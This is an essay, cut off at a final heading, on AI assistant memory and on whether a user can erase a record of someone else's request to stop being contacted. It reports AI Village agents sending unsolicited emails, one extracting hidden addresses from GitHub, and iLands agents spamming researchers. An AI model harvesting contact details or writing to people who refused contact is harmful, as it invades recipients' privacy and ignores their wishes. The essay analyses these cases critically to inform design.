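# User-editable assistant memory and lasting records of other people's requests to be left alone

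## How assistant memory works and what happens to a request to stop

AI assistants are language models with tools that let them act for a user, such as by searching the web, reading a mailbox or sending an email. Most of the widely used ones also have a memory. The company that runs the assistant keeps some information from earlier conversations and supplies it to the model in later ones, so that users do not have to explain their job or diet again. The user can read, correct and delete what is stored, but the people the assistant writes to on the user's behalf, its recipients, cannot. If a recipient asks the assistant to stop writing and the request is stored only in this memory, the user can delete it and the assistant may write again.

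A public case from December 2025 had most of these features. The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, an experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a group chat and pursue goals the operators set. Each agent has its own computer and Gmail account. On 22 December the operators asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, and to get confirmation that people appreciated each one. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page on the episode, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers, teachers and bloggers. One agent worked out that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals the author's email address, even if their profile hides it.

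Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied only "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known developer, asked the agent that had written to him to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness, and to confirm that it had. On 26 December Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, told every agent not to email anyone who had not contacted it first. About forty minutes later he also prohibited unsolicited contributions and comments on GitHub.

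The narrative on that page was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. Its timing is unreliable. It has an agent finding the complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, pulled the underlying logs from the project's website and found that the email to van Rossum went out at 10:28 that morning, Pacific time (18:28 UTC). One agent's comment that the two complaints validated "Adam's new policy" suggests that the agents read them only after the ban was in place. Binksmith's own explanation, which Willison quotes, cites the fury of a third recipient, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, and a public reception worse than the operators had expected. It does not mention the other two men.

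So van Rossum's "Stop" may have had little to do with the restraint that followed. What lasted was an operator's general rule, which went into every agent's instructions and covered everybody. No agent had to remember that one particular man had asked it to leave him alone. The rule has since hardened into a procedure. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, explains that agents must now submit the recipient and the text of any outreach to the operators, who approve it only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Replies to people who have reached out need no approval. (On a careless reading, someone who writes back "Stop" has reached out.)

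A research project can ban writing to strangers, but a commercial assistant can hardly do the same, because much of what its users want is for it to contact people who have not written first, such as asking a plumber for a quote, inviting a speaker or chasing a landlord. Somebody therefore has to keep track of each refusal such an assistant receives. A *stop request* is a recipient's statement that they do not want further contact. An *opt-out record* is any stored trace of a stop request that is meant to prevent later contact. Van Rossum's email was a stop request. It is unclear whether anyone ever made an opt-out record of it, and the general ban left little need for one.

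### What a memory consists of

The Village agents' memory is a text that they add to as they work. After every 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the software prompts the agent to choose what to record. The new entry goes at the end of the existing text. The agent then starts a fresh session with the whole text in its prompt, the material the model reads before it acts. Anyone can read these memories. The one on AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* page for 13 November 2026 opens with the agent's email address, working hours and current goal.

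Consumer assistants build on the same idea. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how models misuse what they remember, describes this formally. A user's memory is a set of short statements, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}. When the user starts a new conversation with a query q, the assistant's software joins M and q into one prompt, p = [M ‖ q], and the model generates its reply from p. In the simplest setting, which many deployed systems use, the software includes all of M every time.

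The model "remembers" something by reading a longer prompt, and the model itself does not change. If the user deletes the statement mᵢ, later prompts no longer include it. Unless the information reaches the model by some other route, the model then has no trace of it, including any sign that Ravi or anyone else was annoyed.

The other consequence is that a note in memory can affect the assistant only by being read. In May 2026 the Village operators asked their agents to improve their own memories, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed a recent failure. Its memory had contained a rule to look for its own earlier messages before sending a new one, but it had sent duplicate feedback anyway. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) quotes its diagnosis that "rules in memory don't run themselves". Another agent, GPT-5.5, addressed the problem by writing a small program that blocks a message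 unless the agent has first filled in a four-field check. This account is also from a model-written narrative, but the mechanism it describes follows from the design. A note such as "Ravi does not want emails" makes the assistant less likely to email Ravi but does not block it from doing so.

It is hard to say how much less likely. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the memory system of June 2026 raised ChatGPT's score from 31.4 to 71.3 percent on OpenAI's own test of whether it takes users' remembered preferences into account. The test concerns preferences such as a vegetarian diet and does not measure how often an assistant would respect a third party's refusal. But the score indicates that even a current system sometimes fails to act on a note that is still intact.

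### What a ChatGPT user can see and delete

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, kept a list of "saved memories". The model wrote these during a conversation, usually because the user had told it to remember something, so users mostly knew what was on the list. A year later OpenAI added a background process that reads across many past chats and compiles what seems useful. Since June 2026 that process has been the core of the system. It also updates memories as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one. Users may now find that ChatGPT has picked up a fact from a conversation about something else.

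OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources ChatGPT can draw on, depending on plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance the user writes), files in the user's library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for context in these sources when it seems likely to help, rather than going through all of them for every reply.

The user's main window onto it is the memory summary, an overview in prose that she can correct. The summary is incomplete by design, so a fact can be missing from it and still be available to the model. Beside a given item she may see the option "Don't mention this again", which makes the model less likely to bring the item up and leaves the original source where it was. She can delete individual saved memories. A further control, "Delete and turn off memory", wipes the remembered information in the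 summary and switches the feature off, though her chats remain, and if she switches it on again later ChatGPT may form new memories from them. (Limited uses of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations continue whatever she chooses.)

Deleting a fact therefore takes several steps. Deleting a saved memory does not remove the conversation it came from, and deleting the conversation does not necessarily remove the saved memory. OpenAI advises that, to remove a fact entirely, the user has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, the regular and archived chats, the library and any connected app. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. A deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and nobody, including OpenAI's support staff, can restore it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that the chat is permanently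 deleted within 30 days unless OpenAI has already separated it from the account and removed identifying details, or has to keep it longer for security or legal reasons.

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, now saves memory by topic during a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes this memory as a list of short files, each of which the user can read, edit or delete. Ordinary chat and Cowork, the mode in which Claude carries out longer tasks, share the same memory. However, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each project has its own memory, and Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer do not use memory. A request to stop that Claude noted in a chat would therefore not reach a Cowork task running locally, even if nobody had deleted it. Deleting a chat does not delete the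 memory entries that came from it.

Gemini ties memory more closely to chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* tells users who want Gemini to stop drawing on a past chat to delete that chat. Instructions that the user has saved separately stay until she removes them. Google also deletes chats automatically after 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or never. The exception is chats that human reviewers have looked at, which Google keeps for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, so that neither she nor her assistant can access them. If she deletes an email in Gmail, Gemini may keep using what it learned from it for some days.

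The three companies' memory controls differ, but all of them are designed only for the user. The companies' descriptions don't distinguish between an entry about the user's taste in restaurants and one about someone else's wish to be left alone. OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a preference that memory should respect. This is the user's preference about what ChatGPT says to them, and Stan has no control over it.

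### Dana, Ravi and the deleted note

In a hypothetical case, Dana's assistant emails Ravi on her behalf, and Ravi replies "please stop". The assistant tells Dana about the reply in a chat and saves a note that Ravi does not want to hear from her again. Dana deletes the note. A month later she asks the assistant to get back in touch with people who never took up her offer, and it drafts a follow-up to Ravi.

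Suppose Dana's assistant has ChatGPT's current controls, her Gmail account is connected, and deletion works as OpenAI describes. Ravi's request may still exist in several places.

| Where | Still there after Dana deletes the note? | Can Dana erase it? | Could it affect the follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saved note | No | She already has | No |
| The memory summary | Possibly, if the background process also picked the request up | Yes | Yes |
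| The chat in which the assistant reported Ravi's reply | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the assistant refers back to it |
| The email thread in Dana's mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the assistant opens the thread |
| The email thread in Ravi's mailbox | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's log of deleted memories | For up to 30 days | Not through her memory settings | No, its purpose is safety and debugging |

Dana can erase everything in the table that could restrain the assistant. She can't erase Ravi's own copy of the exchange, which proves that he asked to be left alone and may help him in a complaint, but her assistant never reads his mailbox. She can't erase the log either, but it may well expire before the end of the month, and even while it exists it doesn't affect what the model writes.

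Dana has erased only one of the traces, and the assistant may still find another. If it drafts the follow-up as a reply in the old thread, it will probably read the thread, where Ravi's "please stop" is the last message. If it works from a spreadsheet of names and writes each email from scratch, it has no particular reason to look. Whether Ravi hears from Dana again depends on how the assistant does the task, which neither Dana nor Ravi chose.

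Under the two definitions, only the saved note was an opt-out record, because it was kept to prevent contact. Ravi's email in Dana's mailbox and the chat also contain his stop request, but nobody keeps them for that purpose. By deleting the note, Dana removed the only record meant to give effect to Ravi's request, though almost all the evidence of the request remained.

### Four ways for the note to disappear

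Readers may naturally imagine that Dana deletes the note in the story because she wants to write to Ravi and the assistant keeps objecting. Deliberate erasure like this makes people want a record that the user cannot change or delete.

The note can just as easily be deleted along with everything else. Dana may erase all the assistant's memories because she is uneasy about how much it knows about her, without thinking of Ravi. Claude's "Reset memory" deletes every memory, including those in projects, and Anthropic cannot undo it. The owner of a company's Claude account can also erase all users' entries immediately by turning memory off for the organisation. An outsider would struggle to tell these deletions from one aimed only at the note. Anthropic states that its audit logs for organisations record when an owner switches memory on or off, but not individual members' edits.

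Memory belongs to an account, so if Dana changes jobs and signs up with a different address, the note about Ravi isn't deleted, but it stays in the old account and the assistant in the new one starts with no memory. Changing assistants has a similar effect. Anthropic offers an experimental way to export memory from Claude and import it from other assistants, so Dana could in principle take the note with her. She would have to think of doing so, and she could still delete the note from the new assistant's memory.

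These differences affect what a remedy would have to do. Making the note undeletable would prevent both deliberate erasure and loss in the clear-out. It would not help if Dana opened a new account, unless the company filed the request under Ravi's address and checked mail from every account against it. Even that would fail if she moved to another company's assistant, unless the companies shared their records or Ravi could tell them all about his request. Ravi asked only to be left alone, but the further a remedy reaches, the more people hold information about him.

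### Four answers to where the request belongs

One view is that the assistant's memory belongs to Dana, including the note about Ravi. On this view, she may edit or delete all of it, and she is responsible for the emails sent in her name.

A second view is that the service, meaning the company that runs the assistant or carries its messages, should keep its own record of Ravi's request where Dana cannot erase it. The service should then check outgoing messages against that record.

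Others would let Ravi himself withdraw permission to contact him, or state his wishes somewhere that any sender's assistant must check, without relying on Dana or her assistant's maker to remember.

The remaining view is that the assistant should rely on its own judgement rather than a dedicated record. It would notice from whatever it can see that Ravi wants to be left alone, and decline to write to him or at least raise the matter with Dana first.

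## The case for letting users edit and delete everything

When OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, it told users in its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), "You're in control of ChatGPT's memory." The company repeated those words when it updated the page in April and June 2025. The page makes no exception for what ChatGPT has learned about other people, so on a plain reading, Dana may delete the note about Ravi as freely as a note about her own diet.

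Some writers on technology policy complain that users have too little control over assistant memory. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, argues that users should shape what an assistant remembers because they are the experts on their own lives. They can then correct its mistakes and decide how much risk to accept. Joshi adds that people can judge a remembered fact much more easily than a change to a model's training data. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, ask whether people own or rent their digital memories, and want users to have rights to "carry, correct, and curate" them.

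Control in this sense combines three powers: Dana can read a record, correct what is false or out of date, and erase it even if it is true. She can have one of these powers without the others. People can usually read their credit file and dispute errors in it, for example, but they can't delete the record of an unpaid debt just to hide it from lenders. Similarly, Frazier and Joseph accept that changing a recorded home town may be trivial, but they think some edits could undermine trust in whole systems once agents deal with doctors, insurers and banks.

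### The arguments, tried on Dana and Ravi

People object most readily to records they cannot see. Frazier and Joseph warn that without clear rules an agent's memory could become a "permanent surveillance file". *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the US think tank New America, points out that a user who has no screen for viewing the memory can't review it, edit it or withdraw her permission. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. When she later applies for disability accommodations, the assistant uses that request, unprompted, to recommend insurance cover. A secret list of everyone who has told Dana to go away would be more intimate still, because it would show which friendships had ended and which clients had lost patience with her.

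Now suppose Dana can open her settings and read "Ravi asked on 3 March not to get emails from you", but finds no delete button beside it. She may resent this, but the company has hidden nothing from her. The objection to secret records is a reason to let her see the record, but not to let her erase it. A better argument for erasure is that companies shouldn't hold such lists at all, because a list that Dana can read can still leak. Frazier and Joseph point out that the longer memories last, the more likely misuse, subpoenas and breaches become.

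A note about a refusal is also sensitive for both people. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 American users about things they had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. They sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories, three of which concern other people: romantic relationships, family and close relations, and tensions with anyone else, such as a friend or colleague. All the participants had been recruited because they had already wanted an assistant to forget something, so the survey doesn't measure how common the wish is. But it shows that users worry about records of their relationships as well as about medical and financial details.

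Xu and colleagues then built a filter, FENCE, that keeps whole conversations out of memory if they fall into categories the user has chosen to protect. All 15 categories start switched on. A chat in which Dana's assistant reports that Ravi wants no more emails could easily count as interpersonal tension. FENCE would then prevent the assistant from saving the note and, by default, delete the chat after 24 hours. Dana would lose the record of Ravi's request because of a sensible privacy setting, without having decided anything about Ravi.

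Ravi's privacy matters too. He may have written "please stop, I've just lost my job and can't face this". He presumably wants Dana's assistant to forget the reason and remember the request. If Dana alone decides what to delete, she may delete the request and keep the reason. The note's sensitivity is a good argument for erasing his explanation but a weaker one for erasing the fact that he asked her to stop, though even that fact reveals something about both of them.

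The note may also be wrong. Frazier and Joseph worry about what an agent infers from a user's conversations with other people, and a note about Ravi would come from such a conversation. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and they report that memory condensed passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. An assistant could similarly condense "please stop, I'm swamped until Easter" into "Ravi does not want to hear from Dana".

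Dana should be able to fix an error in the note. But if nobody checks her corrections, she can also change the note to "Ravi is happy to hear from Dana", which is worse than deleting it. A service could compare her correction with Ravi's email in her mailbox. She would need to remove the note to correct it only if Ravi never made the request, for instance because someone forged the request. So the risk of error is a reason to let Dana correct the note, with some check on her changes.

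Another argument is that the assistant works for the user. It seems fair to make telemarketers keep a list of people who refuse their calls, because they ring thousands of strangers, but Dana's assistant acts for one person. If Ravi told her human secretary to stop writing, the secretary would pass the message on and Dana would decide what to do. She might have a good reason to write again, for example if Ravi still has her spare keys. A company that locks the note sides with Ravi against its own customer, in a matter it knows little about. Joshi's point that users are experts in their own lives is most persuasive here.

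How far this helps Dana depends on what she is doing. She has asked her assistant to get back in touch with everyone who never took up her offer, which is closer to telemarketing than to asking for her keys. The comparison with a secretary is also weaker than it seems, because Dana can overrule a secretary but can't make one forget. The next time Ravi's name comes up, the secretary can say that he asked them not to write. Dana's authority over her assistant entitles her to the final say on whether an email goes out, and she can have that even if the note stays.

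If the note were locked, Dana could still open Gmail and write to Ravi herself. If the record restrains only the tool, the argument goes, the company is keeping information about two people without giving Ravi what he asked for. This objection applies even if the record is short and accurate and Dana can read it.

However, in the story nobody chose to write to Ravi. Dana gave a general instruction and the assistant picked him from a list. To write to him herself, she would have had to think of him, and might well have remembered his reply. A record that restrains only the assistant would have stopped this email, while still letting Dana write to Ravi by hand if she really wanted to. It would also inconvenience her little, since writing one email by hand takes a couple of minutes. The inconvenience becomes serious only if she wants to write to dozens of people who have refused, and those people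 might welcome the obstacle.

Dana therefore has a strong claim to read the note and to get mistakes in it fixed. Her claim to erase an accurate note rests mainly on the harm of a company holding it at all and on doubts about how much it would help Ravi. Both depend on what the note contains and how often it would stop an unwanted email, so a general right to control the assistant's memory doesn't settle either.

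Some users want control so they can keep things. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user called Deltarune objects that an automatic summary cannot preserve exceptions and priorities as reliably as entries the user has saved. Another participant asks for a way to pin exact memories so that ChatGPT can't rewrite or merge them. OpenAI staff replied that they did not intend the summary to replace saved memories. According to Thurrott, a technology news site, OpenAI redesigned memory in June 2026 because saved memories often went stale and relied on users to update them. An automatic process may drop a refusal from last year as stale, so Dana needs a way to pin Ravi's if she wants her assistant to go on leaving him alone.

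### How much control users have in practice

The best evidence on who creates memories comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), which studied the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, nearly all in Europe or the United States. The users had obtained their data through access requests under European law and gave it to the researchers, who searched for the log message that marks each saved memory and looked at what the user had written just before it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users. Only 84 of these memories, about 4 percent, followed a message containing words such as "remember", "save" or "forget", and ChatGPT initiated the rest.

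A word search misses requests such as "from now on, call me Bob", so the true share is probably a little higher. But Zaman and Hoque used a looser search in several languages on a much larger sample, and they also concluded that ChatGPT had initiated over 95 percent of the entries. Both teams studied the older system of saved memories, and the background process that has since taken over depends even less on users' requests. So if ChatGPT saved a note about Ravi, it probably did so without Dana asking, and whether the note exists depends first on what the model selects to save.

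Dash and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4o to label what the entries contained. About 28 percent included personal data as European law defines it, and 7 percent included data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health data. About 52 percent recorded something psychological, such as a wish, an intention or an emotion. The 28 percent is a rough estimate, because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on personal data only 73 percent of the time.

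Names were the most common type of personal data, but the researchers did not separate users' own names from other people's or otherwise count entries about third parties. The study therefore can't show how often ChatGPT stores something like Ravi's request, and it does not cover the privacy of people users talk about.

Their main accuracy figure, that 84 percent of memories are grounded in what the user wrote, measures word overlap. On average, 84 percent of the words in a memory also appear in the user's messages or earlier memories. A memory can share most of its words with a conversation and still misreport it. GPT-4o also judged whether each memory followed from the conversation, which is more informative. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana,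 the assistant saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." Some of the low ratings were unfair, because GPT-4o did not have access to files users had uploaded. Even so, the results give users good reason to check their memories.

#### What users can see

Checking is harder than the companies' promises suggest. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five assistants on free accounts: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal facts unusual enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. In June and July 2026 they gave the assistants these facts in ordinary conversations. In separate runs they used pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this".

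To isolate stored memory, the researchers deleted the chats and left memory on. They then asked the assistant about each fact ("Do you remember my…?") and compared what it disclosed with what the user could see. In a further test, they deleted both the chats and the memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table gives the results after ordinary conversations.

| Assistant | Facts visible in the memory settings | Facts disclosed at least once when asked about individually | Answers disclosing a fact 48 hours after full deletion |
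|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | None | 30.1% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | None | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |

ChatGPT could produce nearly twice as many facts as its settings page showed. Asking it "What do you remember about me?", as a careful user might, brought out only 31.3 percent, fewer than the settings page did. Claude's settings page revealed as much as the individual questions did. So companies can give users a complete or nearly complete view of memory, but most of those tested did not.

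#### What deletion leaves behind

Deletion was also unreliable, though the figures in the last column are hard to interpret. ChatGPT disclosed a fact in 35.0 percent of answers after Jarin and colleagues deleted only the chats, and in 26.7 percent after they deleted the memory too. Copilot's rates were 24.8 and 23.8 percent, so deleting its memory made almost no difference. Yet in the runs with pasted text, Copilot's rate after full deletion was only 1.9 percent. Such a large difference within one product suggests that an uncontrolled factor varied between runs.

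The audit's 48-hour wait was also short compared with the 30 days that OpenAI allows itself to delete a chat permanently, so some of the information it detected may have been awaiting deletion. OpenAI was also preparing to move free accounts to its new memory system at about that time. The audit is good evidence that a user can follow the deletion steps and still find the assistant using the information two days later, but it can't show how long this lasts.

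Jarin and colleagues also gave Gemini access to email and prompted it to send messages while its memory was on. In 31.9 percent of cases, the message contained the remembered fact they were testing for, although nobody had mentioned it in the current session. The leaked facts included a home address and the names of family members. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke such leaks, so the rate in ordinary use is likely to be lower. But the test shows how Ravi's refusal, kept in the memory of Dana's assistant, could end up in an email to someone they both know. The case for letting Dana erase the note is stronger if the assistant might repeat it to others.

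A smaller experiment helps explain why deleted information persists. For *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (June 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues built their own memory system so that they could see every copy. They planted made-up codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in old chat histories and had a model summarise the chats. They then deleted the codes from the chats but left the summaries alone. The model could still reveal a code in about 20 percent of cases, the same rate at which the summaries revealed codes when the researchers had deleted nothing. In most other cases, the summary had never included the code. When the researchers also rewrote, removed or redacted the summaries, the rate fell to zero.

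This is encouraging for users who want real deletion, because it shows that a developer who keeps track of every copy can remove them all. The experiment was small, with 50 histories in each deletion test, and the codes were artificial. The researchers looked only for exact copies, but a summary can easily keep the meaning of a remark in different words. In a separate test of one of their models, recall of exact strings fell from 40 to 32 percent when they replaced the full chats with one-sentence summaries, while recall of more general facts hardly changed. A refusal is a general fact, so it would probably survive summarising more often than the codes did.

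### A stop request that Dana believes she has deleted

The auditors deleted chats and memory together, but Dana deleted only one note and left the chat about Ravi's reply in her account. The background process may read that chat again and put the refusal back into ChatGPT's memory, and the new entry may not appear in her memory summary. Her assistant might then hesitate to write to Ravi without her knowing why. Frazier and Joseph and New America both object to this kind of hidden record, which could arise here without anyone deciding to protect Ravi.

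It also isn't much use to him, because a summary is more likely to keep the sense of his request than his exact email address. The assistant could remember that one of Dana's contacts wanted to be left alone but have no way to tell which one.

The decision to delete may not be Dana's either. If the owner of a ChatGPT Business workspace turns memory off, OpenAI deletes every member's saved memories, including any that Dana wanted to keep. A company's Claude account works the same way.

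These failures are a reason for companies to make deletion work, not a reason to give users less of it. But they do affect the comparison with a locked record. Dana doesn't fully control her assistant's memory today, because the company may already hold traces of Ravi's request that she can neither see nor reliably remove. A record she could read but not erase would take away a power she has only in part, and she could at least see what the company had kept.

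## The case for a record the user cannot erase

If Dana respects Ravi's wish to be left alone and remembers it, she needs no record. If she respects it but is likely to forget, a note she can delete is enough, as long as she doesn't remove it the next time she clears out her assistant's memory. But if she wants to write to him anyway, she can delete the note first, so it doesn't protect him.

A note that Dana can delete protects Ravi if she forgets his request, but not if she changes her mind. He has no way of knowing whether the note still exists, and he learns that it is gone only when the next email arrives. For this reason, the proposal is that the service should keep the record in a form that Dana can read but not erase.

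### How messaging companies handle STOP

Businesses often pay another company to deliver their texts and newsletters. These delivery companies have long had to choose between a paying sender and a recipient who wants the messages to stop, and the law has often decided for them. On the sender's behalf, they keep a *suppression list* of addresses or numbers that the sender should not contact.

Twilio carries text messages for businesses. When someone replies STOP, Twilio adds their number to its own block list and then passes the reply on to the business. It rejects any later text to that number with error code 21610 until the recipient texts START. The block remains even if the business loses or deletes its own copy of the request.

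A business that sends newsletters through Mailchimp can reverse an unsubscribe that it entered itself, for example while tidying its list. If the reader clicked the unsubscribe link, only the reader can undo it, by filling in a signup form that records the date and time. According to Mailchimp's *Delete Contacts*, a business can delete a contact entirely. Mailchimp then erases the person's personal information and anonymises their data in the business's reports, but the business still can't add them back. Mailchimp presumably keeps some trace of the address to block this, perhaps in hashed form. So a service can let a sender erase nearly everything about someone and still stop the sender from writing to them.

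Bird's *Record messaging preferences over the API* describes a store of consents and refusals that businesses' software accesses through an API. A business cannot use the API to delete an opt-out that the recipient made. Bird also orders statements by when people made them, not by when Bird received them, so a business cannot cancel a refusal from June by uploading a consent form from March.

Yet Bird lets a business resume mailing someone who has unsubscribed if it records a new consent with a date. Twilio's *Consent Management API* similarly lets a business override a STOP by submitting an "opt-in". The business gives a source for the consent, such as a website, but may leave out the date. According to Twilio's *Consent Management API Now Supports Toll-Free Network-Level Opt-Out Overrides* (2026), businesses can now do the same for toll-free numbers in the US and Canada, where until August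 only a text from the recipient could lift the block. Twilio expects the recipient to have given fresh consent elsewhere, but the procedure doesn't include asking them. Twilio lists "Fewer Failed Sends" among the benefits for its customers.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, has the weakest protection for opt-outs. It too adds a number to an opt-out list after a STOP and blocks further texts. But its *DeleteOptedOutNumber* lets the business remove the number, up to once every 30 days. AWS's blog says this limit is meant "to curtail abusive sending". With *DeleteOptOutList*, a business can also delete a whole list and every number on it, once none of the business's phone numbers use the list. Both AWS and Twilio let businesses turn off automatic opt-outs and manage refusals themselves, though Twilio doesn't allow this for toll-free numbers.

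Of these four companies, only Mailchimp requires the recipient to take part in lifting the block. At Bird and Twilio, a dishonest business can bypass the block by falsely claiming that the recipient consented. Their rules still protect people better than a note that Dana can delete without stating anything, because the business has to make a false statement about a particular person, and a regulator could later ask it for proof.

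An assistant company that copied these systems would also have to decide what counts as a refusal. By default, Twilio blocks further messages only when a reply is a single keyword such as STOP or CANCEL. It treats "STOP PLEASE" as an ordinary message, so Ravi's "please stop" would not have triggered a block. An assistant can interpret freer wording, but it would record Ravi's request only if its language model interpreted his email correctly.

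### iLands and the forty emails

In September 2026, a start-up's AI agents flooded people's inboxes. In July, PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) had introduced iLands, a network on which people create agents that keep their memories, earnings and relationships from day to day. Agents spend tokens, the network's currency, to reason, communicate and use tools. An agent that runs out goes dormant until it gets more, so it has a reason to look for paying customers.

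Many agents emailed people to offer their services. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the writer Ernie Smith reported receiving more than a dozen messages in three days, offering to do his research for around $25. One opened by correcting the poem on his website's error page. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) listed other offers, such as describing what street-view maps show or explaining what an AI agent is. Three more emails arrived in the few hours it took to write the article.

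Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, told Koebler that he had received about 40 in a week. Nearly all began with his research, and most asked for a donation or offered paid work. Mint (2026), reporting on an article in *Nature*, later gave Sebo's count as more than 50 in one week.

Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo on X. Tang's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but Tang accepted that the burden on recipients was just as real. Tang wrote that iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was still reviewing ways to stop several agents approaching the same person, limits on how much agents could send, and "stop-contact controls". Koebler confirmed that the emails now carried an unsubscribe link, which let people opt out of all iLands email or of an individual email, presumably meaning the agent that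 sent it.

If nobody coordinated the emails, many agents must have independently chosen to email Sebo. Their memory, which PawLogic had advertised as the network's main novelty, could not have prevented this. An agent can remember a refusal only if it has received one, and many of these agents were presumably writing to Sebo for the first time. The iLands website showed more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September, and each could have written to Sebo once even if all of them had respected every refusal they received.

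Outsiders appear to have confirmed only one of the promised measures, the unsubscribe link. Lijin Chen, a co-founder, told *Nature* that iLands had anti-spam filters, platform rules and a way for agents to report bad behaviour, but could not guarantee that these would always work. It is unclear whether the network records a refusal from someone who replies "stop" instead of clicking the link. The agents still have a reason to write to strangers. In October the iLands home page featured an agent called Pip, which had emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for work and received a paid commission.

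### A check before every email

A suppression list needs a *send-time check*, code that compares each outgoing message with the opt-out records and blocks a match. Dutch AI Agency's *Code-as-promise* (2026) describes a very small one. The agency is an experiment in which two AI agents, Claude and Codex, try to earn enough to keep themselves running. Their cold emails ended with the line "Reply STOP and we will not email again." For about two weeks, the agents had no code to enforce that promise. The first STOP came on 3 May 2026. The agents noticed it about eleven hours later and added the check the same morning.

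The first step was to record the request in a table. Each row holds the date, the person's address, the reason for the entry, a reference to the reply in the inbox, a pointer to the original email and the name of whoever added the row. The reference lets anyone who doubts the entry compare it with what the person wrote.

Before sending each email, the program reloads the table and searches it for the recipient's address, ignoring capitalization. If it loaded the table only at startup, it would keep emailing people who opted out after that. The program searches the table before contacting the mail provider, so a blocked email never leaves the computer.

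If the program can't find the table, it sends nothing. A missing table might mean that nobody has opted out, or that somebody deleted the file by mistake. The program also logs the emails it doesn't send, so the operator can find out why an expected one never went out.

The code and its tests took about half an hour, and the accompanying rule took another hour to write. The agency reported that the agents had since emailed nobody on the list. However, Claude wrote the post on the day of the first STOP, when the list had one name and the check was a few hours old.

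The table's main weakness is that the operator and both agents can edit it. If Dana ran this system, she could delete Ravi's row and the next email would go out. She could also empty the table, because in the published outline the program refuses only when the file is missing, and an empty table would load normally. Version control keeps earlier versions of the file, so her edit would leave a trace. To stop her, a service would have to keep the table and run the check on its own servers.

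The code also covers only email. The agents also post on the social network Farcaster, comment on programming sites and send direct messages. In those places they rely on reading a written rule, which they may fail to follow, as an AI Village agent failed to follow its own. The agency would like one record per person, but it often can't tell which usernames belong to the owner of an email address. Anyone with a copy of the project's files can also read the table, which contains the addresses of the people who asked to be left alone.

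Someone might still prefer to show the model the list and let it weigh each refusal against the reasons for writing. *Authority Before Utility* (Shu, 2026) studied a similar choice about memories that a user has since changed or deleted. Suppose each memory i has a usefulness score Uᵢ, and rᵢ is 1 if the assistant may no longer use it and 0 otherwise. A system that weighs usefulness against permission ranks memories by Sᵢ = Uᵢ − λrᵢ, where λ is a fixed penalty. A hard rule removes every memory with rᵢ = 1 before the system ranks the rest.

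Under the penalty, a forbidden memory j still outranks a permitted memory k if its lead, Uⱼ − Uₖ, is greater than λ. Shu shows that no fixed λ is safe if the scale of the scores can change. Multiplying all the scores by any number greater than λ/(Uⱼ − Uₖ) puts j ahead, even though this does not change the order of usefulness. In Dana's case, a penalty for Ravi's refusal would stop the follow-up only until Ravi looked like a good enough prospect.

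Shu then compared the two methods on 185 test questions with a small language model, Qwen3-8B, using a version of the penalty that doesn't depend on the scale. The error rate was 4.04 percent with the hard rule and 19.66 percent with the penalty. But half of the error measure was whether withdrawn information appeared in the answer, and the hard rule had removed that information before the model saw it. Shu also supplied correct labels for what the model could use, and ran this test after abandoning a planned one that had design faults. The experiment is weak evidence of how a capable assistant would treat Ravi, but it suggests that a refusal should act as a filter if the service means it to be binding.

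### How far one refusal should reach

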